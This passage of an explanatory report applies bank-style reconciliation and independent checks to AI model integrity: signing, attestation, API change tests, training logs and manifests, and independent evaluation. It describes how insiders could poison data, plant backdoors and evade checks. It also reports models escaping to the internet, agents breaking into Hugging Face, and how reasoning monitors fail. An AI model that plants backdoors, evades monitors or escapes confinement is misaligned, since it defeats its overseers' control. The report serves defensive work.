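Knight also had breaks that nobody was responsible for resolving. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order piled up in a holding account called the 33 Account. Senior staff saw it growing, but it held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but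 exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Knight also didn't compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it, which would have shown 212 coming in and millions going out.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. A signed list of what each server should contain would have shown them that the eighth server was faulty. The SEC (2013) announced in October 2013 that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

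### Tools for signing models

Several free tools can produce the signed manifest. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software, which handles models of any size or format, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a standard format for the signatures. One signature covers the hashes of the weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizer, so swapping any of these files invalidates the whole set.

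An insider who copies a private key can sign whatever she likes until somebody cancels the key. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training software first proves its own or the developer's identity, and the service then records the signature and certificate in a public log. A rogue employee who signed a model in the company's name would leave an entry there, but this helps only if somebody at the company regularly compares the log with its list of releases. A company that wants to keep its signing private can run its own copy of Sigstore, but outsiders then can't read the log.

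Signing has spread mainly among companies that publish models for download. NVIDIA signs models just before adding them to its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Developers who keep their weights private also have reasons to sign them. Google (2025) points out that different teams often train, fine-tune and deploy a model, which gives a malicious person opportunities to tamper with it.

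### Admitting only reviewed software

Signing files doesn't prevent anyone from running an unsigned one unless the servers refuse to load it. Google enforces such a check on its own software with Binary Authorization for Borg, the system that runs its programs across its machines. According to Google (2019), a colleague must approve each code change before it enters the company's central repository. Google then builds the program from the repository in a way that others can verify. When somebody tries to start the program on Borg, the check blocks it if it isn't properly authorized. The check also records the code and configuration of the programs it covers.

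Google says it uses this check because of insider risk. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* reports that by May 2024 the check applied to every service running on Borg. It covers configuration as well as code. A developer could treat system prompts as configuration, which would prevent anyone from putting an unreviewed prompt into service.

Google sells a similar check to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* warns that without one, an insider could bypass the usual release process and an employee in a hurry might skip the tests. But a check at startup can't detect later changes, and a model may run for weeks, so the developer still needs to hash its files again while it runs.

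### Asking the hardware

So far, the checks rely on the server to report its own hashes. An insider who administers the server could make it always return the approved hash, so she would be writing both records. The checker could ask for a hash of the file combined with a fresh random number, so that an old hash couldn't be reused. But the insider could keep the approved file on disk to compute these hashes while the server ran a different one.

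Hardware attestation makes it harder to pass off unapproved software as approved. As a server starts, a chip hashes each piece of software before it runs. The chip then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into it and that the server's administrator can't extract. A checker on another machine verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the approved list. The developer can also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to servers that pass.

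Chips that can do this are already on sale, including some that run AI models. Banerjee and Aarne write that the check on served models would ideally go through a hardware-enforced channel, so they seem to see this as a goal rather than normal practice. Attestation also requires the developer to trust the manufacturer and to update the approved list whenever it updates its server software. If the approved software has a flaw, an insider can exploit it after the machine has passed the check.

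### Grok in July 2025

Somebody altered the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in May 2025. In a second incident that July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI disabled it on X on the afternoon of 8 July.

xAI later published an explanation, which a web page called *groks instructies* reprints. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the chatbot, and the update added a set of outdated instructions to the ones Grok received. It was live for 16 hours. xAI's staff experimented with the instructions and traced the behavior to three of them. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to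 reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. The result, according to xAI, was that Grok reinforced whatever views it found in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI did have a release process. It tested each new model on its own, then tested it again once connected to the chatbot, including the chatbot's system prompt. It did not explain whether the upstream update went through any of these tests. A hash of the weights would have shown nothing wrong, since xAI said that the problem was independent of the model. If the code added the old instructions after loading the approved prompt, as the explanation implies, the prompt file would have had the right hash too.

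xAI deleted the instructions, tested Grok again on the posts that had set it off, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. Its explanation left out an earlier change, though. In an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. To work out how much each change contributed, an outsider would need the complete text that Grok received before and during those 16 hours.

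### What a matching hash can miss

For most chatbots, software assembles the input text separately for each request. It may combine the system prompt with the date, tool descriptions, saved facts about the user and search results. Since the text differs each time, no single hash can cover it. The developer can hash the fixed parts and the code that combines them, but it should also save the full text of a random sample of requests. A separate program can then remove everything that came from an approved part or a known source and report whatever is left. At xAI, the report would have contained the outdated instructions. The saved requests contain users' private messages, so the developer would have to restrict who can read them.

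Even if every file is correct, a request may go to the wrong server. In 2025 Anthropic had infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers, and notes that the bugs went undetected for weeks even though they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Those were accidents, but an insider could deliberately send a chosen customer's requests to her own server in the same way. To catch this, a developer can log which server and model version answered each request, and have staff outside the routing team compare those logs with the incoming requests.

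Developers often quantize a model to save memory and money, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. Rounding from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks a 1,000-gigabyte file to about 250 gigabytes. The quantized file has a different hash from the approved original, and nobody can tell from the hash whether someone also changed the weights in some other way. The developer therefore has to test and approve the quantized file separately. If the rounding procedure always gives the same result, a second team can repeat it from the approved original and check that the two hashes match.

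An insider may also leave the file alone and change the weights after the server has loaded them into memory. Hashing the file again won't reveal this, and the evidence disappears when the server restarts. Regular restarts limit how long such a change can last. A checker can read the weights back from memory, but servers often split them across several chips, so she would need a separate approved hash for each part.

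Finally, the approved file itself may be bad. If an insider planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, it was already in the weights when staff computed the approved hash, so all 400 servers will match that hash while running the backdoored model. Finding the backdoor is a job for the people who test the model's behavior (see "Testing behavior changes by people who did not make them").

### How outsiders can test a served model

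Customers who use a model over the internet can't hash its files. They can only send text and look for changes in the replies. Replies vary even when nothing has changed, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random, so customers need a statistical test.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares three such tests. One repeatedly gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares its scores. Another, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of its answers to 25 prompts. The third, which the paper introduces, relies on log probabilities, the figures the software uses to pick the next token. Some providers return these for the most likely tokens.

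In the log-probability test, the tester sends the single letter "x" ten times, asking for one token in reply each time, and sends it ten more times later. The log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same, partly because servers process several customers' requests together. She therefore averages each token's log-probability on each occasion and measures how far the two sets of averages differ. Then she splits all 20 results at random into two groups of ten many times, measuring the difference each time. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, she concludes that the model has changed.

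The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, by training them a little more, adding noise or deleting weights. They measured each test's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUC | Cost of testing every hour for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
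|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the test is far cheaper and detects much smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions needed one in sixteen to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a cheap way to train a model further by adding a small set of weights. This is a serious gap because an insider working alone could use LoRA. It is also unclear how well the results apply to models hundreds of times larger.

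The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints. Their test can't distinguish an ordinary software update from a swapped model.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log probabilities. For the others, their 2026 paper describes a test that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost the same score. When the tester sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, as low as possible, the software picks each of the two tokens about half the time.

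A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie. The probability of each token is proportional to e^(score/temperature). If both tokens score 10 and the temperature is 0.001, an edit that raises one score to 10.01 makes that token about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely as the other, and the tester sees the same reply every time. If the scores had been 12 and 10, the same edit would have made no visible difference.

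To find border inputs, the tester sends each random prompt three times and keeps the prompts whose replies differ. For most of the commercial models the researchers tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They ran the method on 131 endpoints. In laboratory tests, it was about as accurate as using log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

If a model's weights are public, a customer can compare a provider's replies with those of a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a statistical test for making this comparison, which outperformed two others given the same number of requests. The cases it covers include a provider that secretly answers some requests with a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 instead of the original.

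All these tests produce false alarms. Testing 189 endpoints every hour, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, would produce about 45 a day. An insider may also be able to evade the tests, because a request containing only the letter "x" is easy to recognize and send to the approved model. Tests that compare a model's replies with its own earlier ones will also pass a model that was already bad when testing began.

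When a test finds a change, only the developer can explain it. Many providers offer endpoints tied to a fixed version of a model, which customers expect to stay the same. If providers also published the time and reason of every change to those endpoints, customers could check their alarms against the list and ask about any without a matching entry.

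## Controlling a training run while it is under way

During a training run, there are no approved weights to check the model against. A run of 100,000 steps goes through 100,000 versions of the model, and nobody has tested or authorized any of them. If an insider alters the run, the alteration is already in the model by the time colleagues have a finished version to test.

Engineers also keep changing the run itself. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Meta's paper on the model describes other changes, such as lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint when the loss shot up. A rule against changes would have ended the project early. A developer can instead require that every departure from the plan have an author and a reason, and that somebody else check both.

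### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training happened at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. On 19 October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that an intern, whom it had fired in August, had "maliciously interfered" with model training that summer. He had disrupted a training task of his own team, which worked on commercial uses of AI, according to Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

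The statement responded to rumors already spreading on Chinese social media. The posts alleged that the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources and had used malicious code to break the training. Some claimed that he had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars, the South China Morning Post reported. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). It also said that the episode had not affected its official commercial projects, online services or large language models. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, nevertheless presents $10 million in damage as fact.

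In November 2024 Reuters, citing the state-owned newspaper *Legal Weekly*, reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern in Beijing's Haidian district for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars), about a ninth of the figure in the Fortune headline. The claim may still understate the loss, since a company has little reason to sue a student for more than he could ever pay.

ByteDance has not published a technical account of what the intern did, so the case gives little help in choosing controls. However, the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported that ByteDance's machine-learning team had trouble finding the source of the disruption, according to Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*. This secondhand report is plausible, because a faulty chip, a bug or a poor setting can also make a run fail or learn badly. ByteDance's engineers at least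 knew that something was wrong. If the intern had planted a backdoor and left the training otherwise intact, they would have had no reason to look.

### What the developer can settle before the first step

Reconciling a training run takes two records. One of them can be the plan, which staff sign before the run starts and which the training team can't edit afterwards. It can cover at least five things:

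- **The data.** A manifest lists the hash of every document and how often the run should use it.
- **The code.** The plan gives the exact version of the training program and of the filters that cleaned the data.
- **The settings.** These include the learning rate, its schedule and the number of documents in each step.
- **The graders.** In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. The plan records each grader's version and what text it may see.
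- **The random seeds.** A computer generates its "random" choices, such as the order of the documents, from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed it makes the same choices again.

The seed needs control too, because it determines the order of the training data, and Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can slow or derail training by changing only that order. Somebody should therefore fix the seed before the training team knows which order it will produce.

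A good manifest also records where each document came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the web address and collection time for text from the internet, and the model's name for text that a model wrote. Recording the name guards against subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's text can pick up one of its traits even if the text has nothing to do with that trait. This happens only if both models descend from the same original model. A person reading the text would find nothing wrong with it, so the model's name may be the only clue.

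The filters need as much protection as the data. An insider who swaps a filter for a weaker one can let in poisoned text from outside without writing any of it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-bad samples and checking that the filter removes them. They also suggest giving different stages of the filtering to different teams, so that no insider understands all of it. They admit that this slows the work down and leaves some knowledge with only a few people.

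### What the developer can record during the run

The second record is the log of what happened. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a complete log might contain, for every step, the weights before and after, the size and direction of each adjustment, the settings, the loss, the seeds and the batch of data. They expect storage to be a serious obstacle. Saving 1,000 gigabytes of weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 100 million gigabytes.

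A developer can record all the data a model saw in training while keeping only a sample of its weights. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps takes 100,000 gigabytes, a thousandth of what saving one at every step would take. The loss adds only a single number per step. The log can list each document's identifying number instead of its text, and at 8 bytes each, a billion of these numbers take up 8 gigabytes.

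The log of interventions is smaller still, but people have to fill it in. Each time somebody restarts the run, changes a setting, skips a batch or goes back to an earlier checkpoint, the log should show who did it, when, why and with whose approval. An engineer restarting a failed run at four in the morning will be tempted to write only "fixed". If the software will not restart the run until she has filled in the entry, there is at least a record that somebody can ask her about the next day.

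All of this has to go into storage that nobody on the training team can rewrite, such as a write-once system, which lets people add entries but not alter or delete them.

### How a second team could reconcile the two

Suppose a run stops at step 41,200 because a machine fails, and an engineer restarts it an hour later with a lower learning rate. The next morning, a colleague from a separate team reconciles the day's log with the plan.

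She begins with the data. A program checks that every document that entered the run is in the manifest, and that every document due by that step is in the log. The first check finds text that nobody approved. The second finds text that somebody left out, as an insider might do to keep a model from learning about a subject.

Next she compares the code and settings with the plan. The hash of the training code should match. The learning rate doesn't match, so she has a break. She finds the engineer's entry, sees that a second person approved the change and reads the reason. If the loss had been rising before step 41,200, she can close the break. If it had been falling smoothly, she asks the engineer to explain the change.

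Then she checks that the file the program loaded at the restart has the same hash as the file it saved an hour earlier. The comparison takes almost no effort, because the weights sit in a fixed file while a run is stopped. A restart would also be the easiest moment for an insider to replace the weights in the middle of a run, and a run like Meta's would have had at least 35 restarts.

Finally, she needs at least one record that the training program didn't write. If an insider has altered that program, it may feed the model one document and log another. The storage system keeps its own record of which files the program read, and the software that assigns chips to jobs records how many chips each job used and for how long. These records serve the same purpose as the foreign bank's statement. If they show that the program read 3 million more documents than it logged, somebody has to explain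 the difference.

This kind of reconciliation checks only that the run matches the approved plan. If a dishonest engineer wrote the approved code, her colleague's daily check will not reveal the problem. The method also adds work at the busiest time, and Banerjee and Aarne expect the friction from measures like these to discourage companies from adopting them.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, one of which, Apollo Research, will get training data and records of interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will use them to judge whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. It would have to broaden its review to catch an employee doing the same.

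### Finding 250 documents among a billion

The comparison with a manifest matters most for data, because reading a sample is unlikely to reveal tampering. Suppose an insider has slipped 250 documents into a training set of a billion. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 0.25 percent chance of seeing even one of them (10,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000). For a 50 percent chance, she would have to read about 2.8 million documents, which would take 23 years of full-time work at a minute each.

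The number 250 comes from the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, in which about that many malicious documents planted a backdoor in every size of model tested.

A program that compares the training set with the manifest finds all 250 documents because none of their hashes is on the list. The hashes of a billion documents take up about 32 gigabytes, which fits in a single server's memory. The program reports the documents as unapproved without having to understand them or recognize anything suspicious in them, much as a reconciliation clerk reports a payment that is missing from the ledger.

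An insider can get around this in several ways, and each needs its own answer:

- She may edit a listed document instead of adding a new one. The edited text has a new hash, so the program reports one document too many and one missing.
- She may make the run repeat a listed document thousands of times. This is why the manifest has to include the number of uses.
- She may add the documents after the comparison, while software is cutting and cleaning the text. The developer needs a fresh manifest after each such step, along with a log of the step itself.
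- She may get the documents into the manifest before anybody signs it. All 250 will then match.

The last of these is the serious one, and it doesn't require an insider. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by putting malicious text in public code repositories that its developer used for training. A manifest would have listed that text as properly collected. Reading the data carefully may not catch a backdoor either. Banerjee and Aarne describe "inductive" backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appears anywhere in the training data, because the model arrives at both by generalizing. The manifest shows who added what and when, which is a great help once somebody knows that a model is bad, but it doesn't show that the listed data is good.

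Reinforcement learning requires extending the idea further, because the model produces much of its own training text by attempting tasks, and no one can list that text in advance. The manifest has to cover the tasks, the simulated environments in which the model works and the graders, and the log has to keep the attempts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these among the things that an insider or a misbehaving model could corrupt to sabotage later models, and adds that such damage may build up over time and be hard to detect.

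### Replaying part of a run

A more direct test is to repeat part of the training. The second team loads the checkpoint from step 40,000, trains on the next 1,000 planned batches with the planned settings and seeds, and compares the result with the checkpoint the original run saved at step 41,000. If the original run followed the plan, the two should match.

Nobody would replay a whole run, but a random sample is likely to include tampering that is spread throughout it. Replaying five of 100 equal segments costs about 5 percent as much as the original computing, which is still a great deal of money on a large run. If an insider tampered with only one segment, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. If she scattered 250 documents through the whole run, each segment contains two or three on average, and the sample is almost certain to include at least one.

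That second result holds only if an honest replay gives exactly the same weights, so that any difference is a break. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, because computers round as they add and the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Thousands of chips may finish in a different order each time, and different models of chip round differently. Each discrepancy is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so two honest runs drift apart. The checker has to accept some difference as normal, and the effect of three bad documents among 10 million could easily be smaller than that.

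In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which the trainer saves checkpoints, batches and settings, and a verifier repeats selected steps and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved ones. Two years later, Fang and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could forge a record that passed, using a fraction of the computation earlier attempts needed. That trainer controls the whole record, so an insider whose colleagues keep the checkpoints is in a weaker position.

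Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced "proof of training data" in 2023. The trainer commits to a random seed before training, and the verifier uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. If the trainer claims to have used certain documents in a segment of the run and the model shows no such improvement on them, the claim is probably false. The check doesn't require an exact replay of the run. It is better at catching a company that lies about its data on a large scale than at finding 250 extra documents, because the verifier can't test the model on documents she has never seen.

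Small training runs can be repeated exactly. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced runs to the last digit across three types of Nvidia chip. They did the arithmetic at higher precision than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded the close rounding decisions so that anyone repeating the run to check it could copy them. Their largest language model was GPT-2 with 117 million weights, thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. The extra precision slows training, and the record has to be stored.

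Reinforcement learning also needs the model to give the same answer each time it gets the same request. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported in September 2025 that it had sent one model the same request 1,000 times with randomness switched off and received 80 different answers. After the company rewrote some of the underlying software, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

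The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof that each step followed the rules, which a verifier could check without repeating the training. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system, Kaizen. For an image model with 10 million weights, it took about 15 minutes to prove a single step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

For an insider threat, the least ambitious version of repeatable training is probably the useful one. A second team inside the company has the same chips and software and access to every checkpoint, so it avoids the hardest parts of the problem. It could make a short stretch of training exactly repeatable, accept that this stretch runs more slowly, and choose the stretch afterwards, favoring the steps around restarts and sudden changes in the loss. Banerjee and Aarne call repeatable runs a promising direction that needs more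 research, and point out that auditors who can't reproduce a run will struggle to rule out foul play.

### Errors that developers found late

Developers sometimes disclose that they trained a model with a wrong setting. These accidents give some idea of how long a deliberate change might last.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or bad intent. This check is useful only while the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning. If a grader penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while behaving the same way. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement-learning attempts. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which had already been on sale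 for two months.

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in answers about other things. Staff noticed the pattern in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI published an explanation the following April. The graders used to train ChatGPT's optional "nerdy" personality had favored answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause.

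A daily reconciliation should have caught the first error quickly. The plan would have included a rule that graders see only the answer, and a program could have searched a sample of what the graders received for pieces of reasoning. The reconciliation would have missed the second error, because the graders were the ones OpenAI had intended to use. OpenAI's staff found that error because "goblin" is a rare word and easy to count. An insider who adjusted a grader to favor one supplier's products would choose something harder to notice, and might go undetected for much longer than five months.

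### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a control that would apply before such errors could accumulate. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Anthropic, using a definition from Britain's AI Safety Institute, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them something to build towards and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI.

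The proposal followed a bad summer for the company. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI therefore wrote its guidelines with misbehaving models in mind. Several of them would also get in the way of a misbehaving employee:

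- Staff and AI agents review the training data, and automated graders can't see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.
- The developer keeps transcripts of what its agents do in write-once storage.
- Several senior managers review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* mentions the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the stages of approval.
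- The developer can trace everything that a misaligned model was later used for, such as writing training data or grading other models, and undo its effects.

The last of these would also be valuable after an insider attack. If a company found a secret loyalty in one model, it would need to know at once which newer models had been trained on that model's text.

The alarms would help less. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it works and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's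 output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls all respond to what the model does, so an engineer who adds 250 documents to a dataset would not trigger them, because the model would go on behaving normally.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They do not cover pre-training, which uses by far the most data, or the use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training.

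Safety cases are also hard to apply to a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike an inspected aircraft, a model in training keeps changing, and the case that the managers approved may rest on a dataset, grader or setting that has since been replaced. OpenAI could handle this the way payment software handles an edit to an approved payment. The safety case would name the exact data, code and graders it relies on, and a change to any of them would cancel the approval until the managers had reviewed it again. The daily reconciliation would detect these changes.

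Someone must also be able to judge the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that the methods were at an early stage and that developers and regulators had yet to build the capacity to review safety cases properly. Managers with a veto can stop a run, but they depend on the training team for most of the evidence and also have a launch date to consider.

OpenAI has since suggested requiring companies to prove their safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It would base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. Because the loss log would then help determine whether a company had to stop and justify itself,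 managers as well as engineers would have a motive to alter it. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code and that nobody outside the company can verify them.

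## Testing behavior changes by people who did not make them

Reconciliation can't reveal a fault that somebody hid in the approved plan. Researchers can work out only part of what the weights do, so the developer mostly has to look for such faults by testing how the model behaves. Banks have a similar problem with positions whose value depends on the trader's own judgment, so they have people who did not choose the position check it.

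### How banks check a trader's prices

Suppose a trader holds bonds with a face value of $20 million, issued by a company whose bonds trade only a few times a month, so there is no daily market price to look up. Each evening she enters a price of $98 per $100 of face value. At the end of the month, a controller asks three dealers of his own choosing for quotes and gets $94, $94.50 and $95. Their average is $3.50 below her price, a difference of $700,000 for the whole holding. The bank's policy allows a gap of up to $1, so he lowers the value and the desk has to report the loss.

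The controller works in product control, the accounting group that produces a desk's official profit figures. Banks call his check independent price verification. The Central Bank of the UAE allows dealers to price their own positions daily but wants a unit outside the dealing room to verify the prices at least monthly. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, advises in its guidelines *Accounting issues* (2026) that the units that take the risks should not give final approval to valuations, and that the checking unit should find its prices independently of the desk.

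Product control also explains each day's profit. If a trader's known positions should have gained 50,000 dollars and her desk reports 180,000, the controller has to find out where the other 130,000 came from. It may have come from a position she did not report.

### How banks check their own models

When a product has no market price, the bank calculates one with a mathematical model. An error in the model can hide a loss for years, so banks have staff who did not build the model validate it. The main American guidance on this was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

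The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the deposit insurer FDIC adopted the same text. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance keeps the phrase "effective challenge", which was central to the old one. It means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to get the model changed. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

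The agencies aimed the guidance mainly at banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and they state that supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They left out generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI. For now, an AI developer can borrow the principles of the American guidance, but it does not cover chatbots, even those that banks use.

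The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of validation depends more on the rigor of the review than on where the reviewers sit in the organization. The Basel Committee wants an independent group, reporting separately from the risk-taking units, to validate every material change to a valuation model before use. The Federal Reserve is probably right about honest mistakes, since a separate department that only reads documents will miss most of them. The separate reporting line matters more against an insider, because a dishonest manager can pressure a rigorous reviewer who works for him.

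### What makes a checker independent

An evaluator at an AI company should not report to the person waiting for the release. If the head of a product sets her pay and promotion, she will find it hard to delay his launch over a result she can't fully explain. Having a separate manager doesn't help if the order to release comes from the top of the company (see "Changes ordered by senior management, and checks from outside").

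The evaluator also needs her own data. The bank's controller telephoned dealers himself, and she should likewise fetch the old and new models from the approved store, check their hashes and run both on questions that her own team wrote. If the training team sends her a spreadsheet of scores, she can check little more than the arithmetic. She also needs a separate grader, because training pushes a model towards answers that its grader scores highly. A test that uses the same grader will tend to give good scores even if somebody has tampered with that grader.

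Finally, the evaluator needs the power to block a release. The simplest way is to make the release software wait for her approval, as payment software waits for a second clerk's. Someone must be able to overrule her, or a single cautious evaluator could stop the company's work. The Basel Committee asks banks to have a clear process for quickly settling significant disagreements over valuation adjustments and for taking material valuation issues to the board or a suitable committee. An AI developer could require that any decision to overrule the evaluator come in writing from a named manager senior to both sides.

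Formal powers are not enough if nobody uses them, as the unchallenged adjustments at UBS showed.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

The engineer in the earlier example wants to add a line to a system prompt so that a customer-service model stops promising refunds above 500 dollars. Before anyone tests the line, she writes down that these promises should stop and that nothing else should change. If she wrote this after the tests, she could describe any result as the one she intended.

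An evaluator then tests the old and new prompts on the same 400 questions. He asks each question five times per prompt because the answers vary, which gives 4,000 answers. With the new prompt, promises of large refunds almost disappear, but the model declines to explain the warranty in 12 percent of its answers about warranties, up from 2 percent.

Nobody declared that effect, so the evaluator treats it as a break. The cause is probably innocent, since a line about refunds might well make the model cautious about anything to do with money, but he doesn't have to decide that. The engineer has to give an explanation he can test. If she thinks the phrase "financial commitments" caused the problem, removing the phrase should bring the figure back to about 2 percent. If the company prefers to keep the effect, she adds it to the declared purpose and a second person approves the change again.

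*Alteron* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind of comparison on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. The researchers ran four successive versions of a model on one fixed test set, stored the outputs, and flagged any decline beyond a preset threshold. Over three updates they flagged 16 declines, 11 serious enough to block a release. Only one of the 16 was caused by rounding the weights to fewer bits. A new version could be more accurate overall and still fail more often on inputs where its decision should have stayed the same.

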